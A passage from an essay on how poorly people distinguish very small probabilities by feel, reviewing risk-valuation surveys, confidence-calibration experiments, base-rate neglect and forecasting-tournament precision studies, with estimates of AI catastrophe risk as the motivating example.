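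Before the main interview, respondents in three of the four groups received a visual aid by post. One group received a risk ladder with a logarithmic scale, and another received a ladder with a linear scale. Both ladders showed familiar risks for comparison, such as death by lightning (2 in 10 million a year) and death in a fire (1.5 in 100,000). They also showed pictures of the population in which one death would occur, such as a small town. The third group received a large sheet of 25,000 dots, with a note explaining that 25,000 days is about as long as from birth to age 70.

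With any of the three aids, respondents offered more for the larger cut, while those without an aid did not offer significantly more. Payments were consistent with proportionality in the groups with the dots and the logarithmic ladder, but not in the group with the linear one. Hammitt's essay gives the sizes of these differences from an earlier analysis of the same survey:

| Visual aid | Median payment for the smaller cut | Median payment for the larger cut | Ratio |
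|---|---|---|---|
| None | $232 | $256 | 1.10 |
| Linear ladder | $279 | $383 | 1.37 |
| Logarithmic ladder | $207 | $342 | 1.65 |
| 25,000 dots | $159 | $306 | 1.93 |

(That earlier analysis could not rule out that the linear-ladder group had ignored the size of the cut, whereas the published article concludes that they responded to it.)

People who saw the dots offered less for the small risk reduction and more for the large one than people without an aid. Because the aids were assigned at random, the groups should have had similar incomes and views about air bags. So it seems the unaided group would have cared about the difference between the two reductions if they had understood it.

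The ratio of 1.93 is weaker evidence for proportionality than it looks. Given the standard error in Hammitt's table, the true ratio for the dots group could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.9, and its difference from the unaided group is of borderline statistical significance. The two risk reductions also differed only by a factor of two, so the experiment can't show whether dots would work as well for a factor of ten.

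Showing people a picture of a risk does not always make their payments proportional to the reduction. In a survey of people aged 40 to 75 in Hamilton, Ontario, Maureen Cropper and her co-authors showed risks on a grid of 1,000 squares, let respondents practise adding and erasing squares, and tested their understanding. They then asked whether respondents would pay stated amounts to cut their risk of dying over ten years by 1 or 5 in 1,000. More people agreed to pay for the larger cut, but the average payment was not five times as large under any of the statistical models the team tried. *The Willingness To Pay for Mortality Risk Reductions* (Alberini, Krupnick and colleagues, 2001) reports that payments rose with the size of the cut both in Hamilton and in a survey across the United States.

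When dots help, they may work by replacing the probability with something easier to judge. On a sheet of 25,000 dots, a risk of 2 in 10,000 is five dots, and a person can compare small numbers of dots without any sense of what such a risk feels like. Someone also has to know the probability before drawing the dots. A forecaster deciding between 1 percent and 0.1 percent for an AI catastrophe could make a sheet for each, but she couldn't use the sheets to work out which probability to choose.

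### Chemical plants, one at a time

*Making Low Probabilities Useful* (Kunreuther, Novemsky and Kahneman, 2001) tested much larger differences in probability. It looked at whether people who read about the chance of a serious accident at a chemical plant could tell a safer plant from a more dangerous one.

When each person considered only one probability, the size of the risk had little effect on what people would pay for insurance. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002), a law professor's essay on how people react to risk, reports that the average premium people would pay was the same for risks of 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. Premiums also differed little between risks of 1 in 650, 1 in 6,300 and 1 in 68,000.

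That is much flatter than in the choices between gambles. If we extrapolate the curve that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to losses, the probability weight falls about 24-fold between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million. One likely reason is that their students valued dozens of gambles in a row and could compare the probabilities, whereas each participant in the plant experiments saw only one.

Kunreuther and colleagues explain the result with the psychologist Christopher Hsee's idea of evaluability. A quantity is hard to evaluate if a person has no sense of what counts as a lot or a little of it. In Sunstein's example, risks of 4 in 100,000 and 7 in 100,000 both seem "small" when people consider them separately. When people compare the two, the first is plainly better, but both may still seem small.

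People responded to differences in risk when they were given a more informative comparison. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that laypeople need fairly rich context to judge differences between low probabilities. In particular, they seem to need descriptions of other situations along the probability scale, so that they can draw on their own feelings about those situations. A driver may know how risky a certain kind of trip feels, and she can use that feeling to judge the plant's risk if she is told it is a tenth as large. Surveys about AI extinction sometimes supply reference events for much the same reason.

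This is encouraging because it suggests people have graded feelings about risk that a number alone doesn't evoke. But the researchers told people where the plant belonged on the scale. Someone placing AI catastrophe among familiar risks has to decide for herself where it belongs.

Joint evaluation may also overstate how well people can tell small probabilities apart by feel, because anyone who sees "1 in 100,000" next to "1 in 1,000,000" can order them by counting zeros. Separate evaluation is therefore the better test of whether a probability produces its own distinct feeling. It is also closer to the situation of someone who asks how likely an AI catastrophe is with only that risk in mind.

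### When the outcome is frightening

Most of these surveys involved unpleasant but familiar dangers. When an outcome is frightening, the amount people would pay to avoid it may depend even less on its probability. Sunstein describes an experiment in which Yuval Rottenstreich and Hsee asked people to imagine taking part in a study with some chance of a bad outcome, and to say what they would pay to avoid it. The median person would pay $1 to avoid a 1 percent chance of losing $20, and $18 to avoid a 99 percent chance. The probability made far less difference when the bad outcome was a short, painful electric shock.

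Sunstein calls this probability neglect and argues that strong emotions lead people to focus on the outcome instead of its likelihood. The standard weighting curve does not allow for this effect. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser point out that prospect theory gives no indication that the ratio between the weights of two probabilities would change dramatically with the nature of the risk.

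If a painful shock has this effect, human extinction might have a stronger one. Schade and colleagues similarly found that insurance payments depended more on worry than on subjective probability. Here too, people may know that one chance is larger and still pay the same to stop worrying.

### Other reasons to pay the same

A person may also name the same price for two risks because of her budget. She might set aside $50 for safety and spend it on whatever the interviewer offers. Respondents in the bus survey were told to imagine having £200 to spend on the trip, and Krupnick and colleagues note that people can anchor their answers to such a figure. The median answer was £50 for each risk cut, a quarter of the £200.

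Disbelief can have the same effect. The economist Kip Viscusi suggested that respondents combine the stated risk reduction with their own view of how well the product works. Suppose a driver thinks air bags reduce the yearly risk by 2 in 10,000, and she settles halfway between that and the survey's figure. If the survey's figure is 0.5 in 10,000, she will believe the reduction is 1.25, and if it is 1.0, she will believe it is 1.5. Even if the amount she would pay is exactly proportional to the reduction she believes in, it will rise by only 20 percent when the stated reduction doubles.

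People may also be giving to a cause. Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch argued that answers about public goods express the moral satisfaction of contributing, which depends little on how much the contribution achieves. Carson replies that economists should not judge people's motives as long as they would really pay. Moral satisfaction is a more plausible explanation of flat payments for protecting birds than for an air bag in one's own car. A payment to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe would resemble the bird payment, since nearly all the benefit would go to other people.

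Carson also has a more basic objection to the strict test. In a discussion recorded in the Environmental Law Institute's 2000 proceedings, he said that proportionality follows from the textbook model of risk, that other models exist, and that evidence from real markets is either missing or doesn't support it. He would be disturbed only if people didn't pay more for a larger cut in risk. He thinks careful survey design can generally prevent that, and he counts more than 30 tests of scope with independent samples, far more than critics had acknowledged. The dispute continues. Whitehead (2024) defends his reading of one such test against charges that he made a dozen mistakes, and accepts only one of the charges.

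Hammitt answered that models in which payment is not proportional to the risk reduction have odd implications, such as that it is better to split a large reduction into small ones. In the air-bag survey, the unaided group's median payment was $232 for the smaller reduction and $256 for one twice as large. If each person would pay $232 twice, the larger reduction would be worth $464 when sold in two halves. It is hard to see why splitting it would add $208 to its value.

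Carson seems right that many surveys pass the weaker test, and people do not ignore small probabilities altogether. But a tendency to pay somewhat more for a larger reduction in risk is not enough to distinguish 1 percent from 0.1 percent. Payments that rise by 10 or 20 percent when the reduction doubles are a poor guide to its size.

### From flat payments back to feelings

What people would pay depends on their budgets, their generosity and whether they believe the stated risk, so it doesn't reliably show how likely something feels to them. But these factors don't easily explain the air-bag results, because people who saw the dots and people who didn't had the same kinds of budgets and heard about the same product. The figures alone probably meant little to people, though the dots could instead have made the stated risk more believable. The plant experiments support the first explanation,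 because participants had trouble judging which plants were safer, and that question involves no money.

Together, these experiments are fairly good evidence that a very small probability on its own does not give most people a distinct feeling. Someone who estimates a risk from a feeling therefore has little basis for choosing between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million.

This may have a sensible explanation. Sunstein remarks that one person loses little by treating a risk of 1 in 500,000 as zero, although the same risk would be expected to kill 400 people in a population of 200 million. Hardly anyone has had to make decisions for that many people, so most of us have had no practice at feeling the difference between such a risk and zero.

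The evidence is strongest for probabilities well below those people usually give for AI catastrophe. The largest risk in the plant experiments was 1 in 650, or about 0.15 percent, and the car risks were all below 0.03 percent. Someone who feels no difference between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million might still feel a clear difference between 10 percent and 1 percent, and these surveys give little reason to doubt that. They give more reason to doubt a gut estimate of 0.1 percent, which is close to the range where a tenfold change in risk left premiums about the same.

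## The hard-easy effect and answers given with near certainty

Someone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1 percent is 99 percent sure that it won't happen. Nobody can score that confidence on AI, but psychologists have asked people factual questions and how sure they were of their answers, and have scored tens of thousands of those answers. If answers given with 99.9 percent confidence are right noticeably more often than those given with 99 percent confidence, then differences in confidence are meaningful even near certainty.

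### Hard questions and easy ones

In the usual experiment, a person answers a two-choice question, such as whether Finland or Zambia has the larger population, and states the probability that she is right. The scale starts at 50 percent because she could do that well by guessing. She is overconfident if her average confidence over many questions is higher than the percentage she gets right.

Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff studied how the gap between confidence and accuracy changes with difficulty in *Do Those Who Know More Also Know More about How Much They Know?* (1977). Some of their tasks were almost impossible. Scott Plous's 1993 textbook, *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*, describes one in which people judged whether each of 12 children's drawings came from Europe or Asia. They were right 53 percent of the time, and their average confidence was 68 percent. In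 another, people read market reports on 12 stocks and predicted which would rise. They were right 47 percent of the time, and their average confidence was 65 percent.

On easy questions the gap reversed. When people got more than about three-quarters of the answers right, their confidence fell short of their accuracy. This pattern of overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones is called the hard-easy effect.

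*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) later collected 95 sets of results from experiments of this type and fitted a line to them. According to the line, people who get half of a test right are overconfident by 20 percentage points, and those who get everything right are underconfident by 17. People who get 95 percent right would be a little over 80 percent sure on average, so they would see a nearly 20 percent risk of error when the true risk is 5 percent. People who get 60 percent right would see a risk of about 27 percent when the true risk is 40 percent. The same kind of judgment can therefore overstate or understate a risk, depending on the test.

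### Odds of a million to one

Averages over a whole test give little information about the answers people are surest of. Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Lichtenstein examined those answers separately in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977), the closest thing to a laboratory test of whether people can distinguish very small risks by feel.

In early tests, researchers began with general knowledge questions and looked only at answers that people had rated as 100 percent certain. According to Plous's textbook, only 70 to 85 percent of these were right. Many people confused absinthe, a liqueur, with amethyst, a precious stone, without any doubt. More recent tests give similar results. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT) found that respondents who were 100 percent sure were wrong 15 percent of the time.

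A percentage scale leaves little room between 99 and 100, and people may write "100" when they mean "almost certain". So in the second experiment the researchers asked for odds, which have no upper limit. People saw more than 100 pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning, chose the more common one, and stated the odds that they were right. These are the results at the main levels:

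| Stated odds of being right | Risk of error those odds imply | Actual share wrong | Odds that would have been accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 47% | 1.1 to 1 |
| 3 to 1 | 25% | 29% | 2.4 to 1 |
| 10 to 1 | 9% | 34% | 1.9 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1,000 to 1 | 0.1% | 19% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 | 0.01% | 13% | 6.7 to 1 |
| 100,000 to 1 | 0.001% | 15% | 5.7 to 1 |
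| 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.0001% | 10% | 9 to 1 |

Stated odds were close to the truth up to 3 to 1. Accuracy hardly rose between 3 to 1 and 100 to 1. Above 100 to 1, it rose from 73 percent to 90 percent as the stated odds increased by a factor of 10,000. The odds that would have matched this accuracy increased by a factor of about 3, so very high stated odds carried some information, but not much.

People who gave odds of 10, 100 and 1,000 to 1 that their answers were right implied risks of error of about 9, 1 and 0.1 percent, but they were wrong 34, 27 and 19 percent of the time. At these rates, if one answer was given at 100 to 1, another at 1,000 to 1, and exactly one of them is wrong, it would be the 100-to-1 answer about 61 percent of the time. Guessing at random would identify the wrong answer 50 percent of the time.

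In *Calibration of Probabilities*, a review of this research, Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips drew the same lesson more generally, that people act as though they can make much finer distinctions in their uncertainty than they actually can.

In case participants had not understood odds, the researchers gave a new group a 20-minute lecture on odds and probabilities and a chart for converting between them. They still gave odds of 1,000 to 1 where about 5 to 1 would have been accurate. To test whether people meant the odds they wrote, the researchers offered a bet on every answer with odds of 50 to 1 or better, on terms that would favour anyone whose odds were accurate. Of 42 people, 39 were willing to take it, although they would have lost more than $140 in total. When the researchers played the bets with another group, 13 of 19 people accepted. They were wrong on 12 percent of the answers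 covered by the bets, and the researchers waived their losses.

These figures are now a popular warning against extreme confidence. Alexander (2017), in *Probability and Predictions*, writes that people who see a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong are wrong 5 percent of the time, which makes them fifty thousand times too confident. The 5 percent is half the error rate in the table and is closer to what people achieved in the later rounds of the study. The multiplication is right, but it makes the mistake look stranger than it is. Someone who is right 95 percent of the time has good reason to be confident, but she can't feel the difference between 95 percent and 99.9999 percent, and the scale let her give an answer as extreme as she liked.

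### Errors without bias

A group of critics argued in the 1990s that much of the pattern in these results would appear even if people had no bias towards certainty.

*Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) addresses a contradiction between two lines of research. When experimenters gave people evidence from which the correct probability could be calculated, such as balls drawn from an urn, people's estimates were too cautious. In calibration research, their estimates were too extreme. Erev, Wallsten and Budescu reanalysed three studies and found both results in the same data. People looked underconfident when their estimates were sorted by the true probability, and overconfident when the same estimates were sorted by the stated probability. The researchers explained this with a model that adds random error to otherwise accurate judgments.

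A made-up example shows how this works for small risks. Of 1,000 events, 900 have a true chance of 0.1 percent and 100 have a true chance of 10 percent. A forecaster gets the first group right but misreads a tenth of the second group as 0.1 percent, so she labels 910 events "0.1 percent". On average, the 900 she read correctly produce 0.9 occurrences and the 10 she misread produce 1. That is 1.9 in 910, or about 0.2 percent, so the events she labelled "0.1 percent" happen about twice as often as she said.

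In this version she errs in only one direction, which might itself count as a bias, so suppose she also misreads a tenth of the first group as 10 percent. The events she calls 0.1 percent still happen about 0.2 percent of the time, and those she calls 10 percent happen only about 5 percent of the time. Both of her numbers are too extreme. But if we sort the events by their true chance, she looks too cautious, because her estimates for the 900 events with a true chance of 0.1 percent average about 1.1 percent. Both calculations are correct, even though she understates small risks by half in the first and overstates them elevenfold in the second.

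The mix of events affects her record as much as her errors do. If 900 of the events had a true chance of 10 percent and only 100 had a true chance of 0.1 percent, the same rate of misreading would make her record much worse. Events she called 0.1 percent would happen about 5 percent of the time, fifty times as often as she said.

Juslin and colleagues applied this kind of argument to the hard-easy effect and found several ways it could arise without any bias. One is through the limits of the scale: when confidence can only run from 50 to 100 percent, a person who gets half the answers right can't be underconfident, and a person who gets them all right can't be overconfident. Any random error in reporting then raises confidence on the hardest tests and lowers it on the easiest.

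Another part of the hard-easy effect comes from using the same score twice. Suppose four groups would all get 75 percent right in the long run and are all 75 percent confident. By luck, two score 80 percent on the day and two score 70. The researcher subtracts each group's score from its confidence, so the lucky groups look underconfident and the unlucky ones overconfident. When the researcher plots this difference against the same score, overconfidence appears to fall as scores rise.

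The choice of questions also affects how overconfident people appear. People who write quizzes like surprising facts, so they may pick too many questions on which a sensible guess is wrong. Researchers can instead define a set, such as all German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and draw questions from it at random. Juslin and colleagues compared 35 results from random samples like this with the 95 results from other quizzes. Average confidence was 73 percent in both, but people got 72 percent right on the random samples and only 64 percent on the others. Average overconfidence was therefore 1 point on the random samples and 9 points on the others.

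The psychologists Amos Tversky and Dale Griffin had objected that random questions were simply easier than selected ones. Juslin and colleagues answered this by comparing only hard tests with the same percentage of right answers. Overconfidence was then 10 points for the selected questions and 5 points for the random ones, so the choice of questions mattered even at equal difficulty, though some overconfidence remained with random questions.

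They then corrected 17 of their own data sets for the ends of the scale and for the double use of the score. The remaining effect was small and no longer statistically significant. A test on which people got half the answers right would show about 3 points of overconfidence. They advised caution about that figure because each correction rests on assumptions and they had applied one on top of the other.

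### What the objection leaves standing

The critics made a strong case that the average person answering an average question has no large bias towards certainty, but they did not show that near-certain answers are reliable. The calibration curve for almost 40,000 responses from Juslin and colleagues' laboratory shows that people were wrong on some answers they rated as certain. Average overconfidence can be close to zero because underconfidence in the lowest ratings cancels overconfidence in the highest ones.

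If events that people say have a 0.1 percent chance tend to happen 1 percent of the time, someone who hears a stated risk of 0.1 percent should plan for 1 percent, whether the speaker was biased or made random errors.

More importantly, if the defence is right, felt confidence is a poor guide to the differences between small risks. Random error can explain the long flat stretch in the extreme-odds study only if people's odds were very noisy. A person who feels "quite sure" might write 10 to 1 on one question and 1,000 to 1 on another. Her answers would then not show a bias towards certainty, but her feeling wouldn't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 0.1 percent one. Juslin and colleagues estimated the variance of the reporting error at 0.02, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. If the error is anywhere near that large close to the top of the scale, nobody can recover the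 difference between 99 and 99.9 percent from a single answer.

Juslin and colleagues note that participants may also differ in how they translate confidence into numbers. Suppose one person writes 10 to 1 when she is moderately sure and 100 to 1 when she is very sure, and another writes 1,000 to 1 and 1,000,000 to 1 for the same two feelings. Each distinguishes the two feelings perfectly, but pooling their answers makes the odds look much less informative than they are for either person. The extreme-odds study pooled answers, so it probably understates how well an individual can rank her own near-certain beliefs, though not how badly a stranger would do by taking her "1,000 to 1" literally.

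The questions about causes of death were also unusually misleading. Some pairs lead most people to the same wrong answer, and people can be very sure of it. Most students, for example, picked botulism over lightning as the more common cause of death. This is a good reason not to expect error rates of 10 to 30 percent for near-certain beliefs in general. It offers only limited reassurance about AI, because someone who is sure of an answer to a misleading question can't feel that the question is misleading. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe might be such a question, and people could be wrongly sure that it will or that it won't.

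Overconfidence also appears outside quizzes full of trick questions. *Decision Under Conflict* (Tversky, 1990) includes a manuscript by Tversky and Griffin in which 111 students gave probabilities for 12 events due within two weeks, such as a football team winning or tying its next two games. Tversky and Griffin used future events to avoid tricky questions. The students were 77 percent confident on average but right only 62 percent of the time. With just 12 events, however, a couple of surprising football results could have produced much of the gap.

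In *Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy distinguish three kinds of overconfidence: overestimating one's performance, overrating oneself relative to others, and being too sure that one's beliefs are accurate. They found that the last, which they call overprecision, was the most persistent. Someone who is 99.9 percent sure that AI will not cause a catastrophe could be overprecise, so this finding is some reason to suspect that very small stated risks are too small.

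### When the case is strong and the event is rare

There is also good evidence for the opposite mistake. Tversky and Griffin distinguished the strength of evidence (how extreme it is) from its weight (how much it should count). A glowing letter of recommendation is strong evidence, but it has little weight if the writer barely knows the candidate. They proposed that people respond mainly to strength.

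In one study, students judged imaginary coins that landed on one side three times out of five, without knowing which side. After seeing five heads in five spins, the median student was 92.5 percent sure that the coin favoured heads. After 19 heads and 14 tails, the median student was 60 percent sure. The correct answer is 88 percent in both cases, because only the difference between the numbers of heads and tails matters, and it is five each time. Across the students' answers, the strength of the evidence counted nearly six times as much as the size of the sample, although the two should have counted equally.

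People also give too little weight to the base rate, which is how common something is before one looks at the particular case. In another experiment, 9 out of 10 coins favoured tails. A sample of five heads and five tails is no evidence of which way a coin is biased, so the chance that it favours heads is still 10 percent, but the median answer was 22.5 percent. After seven heads in ten spins, the correct answer was 36 percent and the median answer was 60 percent.

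The same experiment shows how people judge very small risks, because it included another type of coin, of which 9 out of 10 favoured heads. A student who is 92.5 percent sure that a coin favours heads is leaving a 7.5 percent chance that it favours tails. When the correct chance that the coin favoured tails was 10, 1 and 0.4 percent, the median answers left chances of 40, 7.5 and 1.5 percent. These answers are all several times too high, but they are not compressed, since the largest is about 27 times the smallest and the correct ratio is 25. It seems that people can badly misjudge the level of a small risk and still respond well to evidence that lowers it, at least when they see a series of similar cases.

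A third experiment had a less encouraging result. Fifty students heard about coins that came in two types, equally common, one landing heads 60 percent of the time and the other only 25 percent. They saw 12 spins and judged which type they had. The middle column gives the true chance that it was the less likely type, calculated from the stated biases:

| Heads in 12 spins | True chance of the less likely type | Chance left by the median answer |
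|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4.8% | 35% |
| 8 | 1.1% | 30% |
| 9 | 0.25% | 20% |
| 10 | 0.06% | 10% |

Here the true risk fell more than eightyfold, while the judged risk fell by a factor of three and a half. Tversky and Griffin attribute this to the students looking at how well the spins fitted the 60 percent coin and largely ignoring how badly they fitted the alternative. The students gave fairly similar answers when the alternative was a fair coin, although the same spins are much weaker evidence in that case.

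The two experiments suggest different kinds of error. Ignoring a base rate shifts every estimate in the same direction but preserves the differences between them. Ignoring the alternative explanation makes the estimates more alike, because the part that people leave out is what changes from case to case. Someone who asks only how well today's AI incidents fit a story of catastrophe, and not how often such incidents would occur in a future that turns out fine, risks the second error.

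Jay Christensen-Szalanski and James Bushyhead compared doctors' estimates of the chance of pneumonia with chest X-rays for about 1,500 patients who came to a clinic with a cough. About 3 percent of the patients had pneumonia. Among those to whom the doctors gave a nearly 90 percent chance of having it, about a fifth did.

A short calculation suggests how a competent doctor could go so wrong. Suppose a patient's symptoms are ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it. A doctor who goes by the symptoms alone, as if pneumonia had been an even bet beforehand, arrives at odds of 10 to 1, or 91 percent. Starting from a base rate of 3 percent, the same symptoms give a probability of only 24 percent. The doctor has read the patient correctly and left out how rare the disease is. (The doctors may also have had a good reason to lean towards a high number, since missing a case of pneumonia is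 worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray.)

More recent research on health practitioners also found widespread overestimates of disease, according to AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says*. David Larson, a radiologist quoted in the article, objected that such studies really test whether a database retrieves information better than an expert. He has a point, because a doctor can treat patients well without being able to quote a probability, but that also supports the view that a working feel for risk doesn't guarantee accurate numerical estimates. Dawson (1995), in *Cognitive Limitations and Methods for Improving Judgments*, reports both excellent and poor performance by doctors in studies of diagnosis and prognosis.

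Brenner, Griffin and Koehler (2005), in *Modeling patterns of probability calibration with random support theory*, turned the idea into a mathematical model of what they call case-based judgment. A case-based judge responds to the evidence about the case and not to how common the outcome is or how well such evidence predicts it. She therefore predicts rare outcomes too often and common ones not often enough. Her estimates are too extreme when the evidence is poor and not extreme enough when it is very good. The hard-easy effect then looks more like a by-product of giving similar estimates in environments that require different ones than like a fact about confidence.

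### Why a felt 1 percent could be wrong in either direction

Suppose someone feels 99 percent sure that AI will not cause a catastrophe, leaving a 1 percent chance that it will. Two lines of research, both sound enough to take seriously, suggest opposite corrections. The extreme-odds study suggests that 1 percent is too low because she is too sure, while the studies of rare events suggest that it is too high because she has responded to a vivid case and neglected how seldom civilisations end.

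The hard-easy effect can't settle whether the true risk of AI catastrophe is above or below 1 percent, because applying it requires knowing whether the question is hard. In these experiments a question is hard if people often get it wrong, which researchers find out by marking the answers, and nobody has marked the answers to this question. If it belongs with questions that informed people nearly always get right, such as whether a given comet will destroy the Earth this year, people are usually underconfident and the true risk is below 1 percent. If it belongs with questions that informed people often get wrong, they are usually overconfident and the risk is higher. Deciding which kind of question it is requires arguments about AI, to which the psychology of confidence contributes very little.

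Treating the problem as one of random error leads to the same conclusion. Someone who knows that her feeling is noisy should move her estimate towards the typical risk for events of that kind. If her feeling is typically off by a factor of ten, and the true risks of comparable events also typically differ from the middle of their range by a factor of ten, her best estimate is roughly halfway between the felt risk and the typical risk on a logarithmic scale. A felt 1 percent should then become about 3 percent if comparable events typically have a risk of 10 percent, but about 0.1 percent if they typically have a risk of 0.01 percent. These answers differ by a factor of about thirty, entirely because of the choice of comparable events.

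Researchers who have many judgments to score can tell which way people err. Scholars of national security have disagreed about whether officials are overconfident or whether a culture of caution in the profession makes them underconfident. *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025) tested nearly 2,000 officials and found them overwhelmingly overconfident. Nobody can score forecasts of AI extinction this way, but a forecaster who has stated hundreds of small probabilities about other things at least has a record that shows which way she tends to err.

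## Track records of forecasts near zero

A forecaster who has given small probabilities to hundreds of events can count how many happened. But hardly anyone has a useful record for probabilities around 1 percent, let alone 0.1 percent, because telling one small rate from another takes a very long list of forecasts.

### How many quiet forecasts it takes

Suppose a forecaster gives each of a series of independent events a 1 percent chance, and none of them happens. She may start to suspect that the true rate is lower. If it were 1 percent, the chance of seeing no events in n forecasts would be 0.99ⁿ, which first drops below 5 percent, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, when n is 299. Rejecting a rate of 10 percent takes only 29 forecasts without an event.

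Even 299 forecasts may not be enough to reject a rate of 1 percent. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, there is a 26 percent chance that at least one of the events happens, which would prevent that rejection.

The events also have to be independent, which is a hard condition to meet. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to each of 50 outsiders in the same election has made closer to one forecast than 50, since at most one of the outsiders can win.

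Forecasting tournaments are a natural source of long records, but their organisers mostly avoid rare events. The largest was a series that IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers explain in *False Dichotomy Alert* that its questions could not be hopelessly hard or trivially easy, so the organisers chose events that experts thought had a 10 to 90 percent chance of happening. Forecasts near zero came mostly from people updating their answers as a question became easier.

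### What a tournament pays for the difference

Tournaments rank forecasters with scoring rules. The most common rule, the Brier score, barely rewards them for distinguishing a 1 percent chance from a 0.1 percent chance. The score is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 60 percent scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't.

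If the true probability is p and the forecast is f, the average score over many such events is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

The first term comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, so nobody can avoid it. The second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. If someone says 1 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent, the second term is 0.009², or 0.000081.

The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. The average cost of a wrong probability is then

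p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

which comes to about 0.007 for the same mistake. A few other mistakes give a sense of scale:

| True probability | Forecast | Cost in Brier score | Cost in log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.000081 | 0.007 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 1% | 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.01 | 0.020 |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 50 percent when the true probability is 40 percent adds more than 120 times as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 1 percent when the true probability is 0.1 percent. Under the log score it adds only three times as much, so the log score is much better suited to rare events.

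Luck easily outweighs these differences. Suppose one forecaster correctly says 0.1 percent every time and another says 1 percent. Each time nothing happens, the first forecaster's Brier score is better by 0.000099. When an event does happen, her score is worse by 0.0179, which cancels her gains from about 180 questions where nothing happened. A forecaster who wants to win a tournament therefore has more to gain from spending her time on questions near 50 percent.

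### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Even so, the IARPA tournaments provide the best test of how finely people can grade probabilities about world events. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) analyzed 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, the team that won the tournaments. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who helped lead the project, co-wrote the paper. The forecasts covered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

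The researchers made the forecasts less precise by dividing the scale from 0 to 100 percent into bins and replacing each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. They then checked how much worse the Brier scores became. With two bins, for example, every forecast below 50 percent becomes 25 percent. If people's finer distinctions were only noise, rounding would not worsen the scores, and it might even improve them by making overconfident forecasts less extreme.

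They also tried the seven verbal categories that US intelligence analysts use, which run from "remote" to "almost certain". The lowest of these covers only forecasts of up to 5 percent, whereas the lowest of seven equal bins goes up to 14 percent. On the median question, Brier scores rose by these amounts:

| Forecasters | Official seven categories | Seven equal bins | Three bins | Two bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
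| Everyone | 0.9% | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22% |
| Untrained individuals | 0.6% | 0.2% | 3.6% | 10% |
| Trained teams | 0.9% | 2.4% | 11% | 30% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 10% | 55% | 142% |

Superforecasters, the top 2 percent of each year's participants, lost by far the most accuracy from rounding. On average, rounding their forecasts into equal bins made a detectable difference until there were about 11 bins. This is good evidence that some people's probabilities contain more detail than a few verbal categories can express. The skill also seems at least partly learnable. People who received an hour of training or worked in teams made more useful distinctions, while education and numeracy hardly mattered once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy.

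But 11 equal bins, each about 9 percentage points wide, still put 1 percent and 0.1 percent together.

For forecasts between 0 and 14 percent, the effect of rounding to about 7 percent depended on who made them. Rounding worsened superforecasters' Brier scores by 32 percent on the median question and 86 percent on average. For participants as a whole, the average Brier score got 3.4 percent worse but the median got slightly better, and under the log score both improved. A forecast of 1 percent gets a better Brier score on average than one of 7 percent only if such events happen less than about 4 percent of the time. Events that ordinary participants rated near zero apparently happened often enough that the rounded forecasts were about as accurate as the originals.

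According to the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, Friedman said that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events. That fits the superforecasters' results, but the gains look bigger than they are when expressed as percentages. If a forecaster gives an event a 1 percent chance and it doesn't happen, her Brier score is 0.0001. Rounding her forecast to about 7 percent raises the score to 0.0051, about 50 times as much, but that increase is only half the average increase from forecasting 50 percent when the true probability is 40 percent.

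Rounding to the official categories reduced superforecasters' accuracy far less than rounding to seven equal bins, although both systems have seven steps. This is probably because the official system separates forecasts of up to 5 percent from forecasts of 10 percent. With those kept apart, treating every forecast in the lowest category as 3 percent reduced accuracy only slightly. So the superforecasters clearly knew the difference between "almost certainly not" and "probably not", but the study gives little evidence of useful distinctions below 5 percent. Such distinctions affect the Brier score so little that the study could hardly have detected them. Nearly a fifth of all the forecasts were exactly 0 or 100 percent. Because the log score penalises a wrong forecast of 0 infinitely, Friedman and colleagues changed these answers to 1 and 99 percent before applying it, which erased any difference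 between "impossible" and "one in a hundred".

The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, too. Nobody knows whether the superforecasters' advantage would survive over decades.

### What buyers of cheap contracts get for their money

Prediction markets supply far more data on forecasts near zero. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people commonly read a price of 5 cents as a 5 percent chance. In many kinds of betting markets, bets on unlikely outcomes (longshots) earn worse average returns than bets on likely ones (favourites). This is called the favourite-longshot bias, and the natural explanation is that bettors overestimate small chances.

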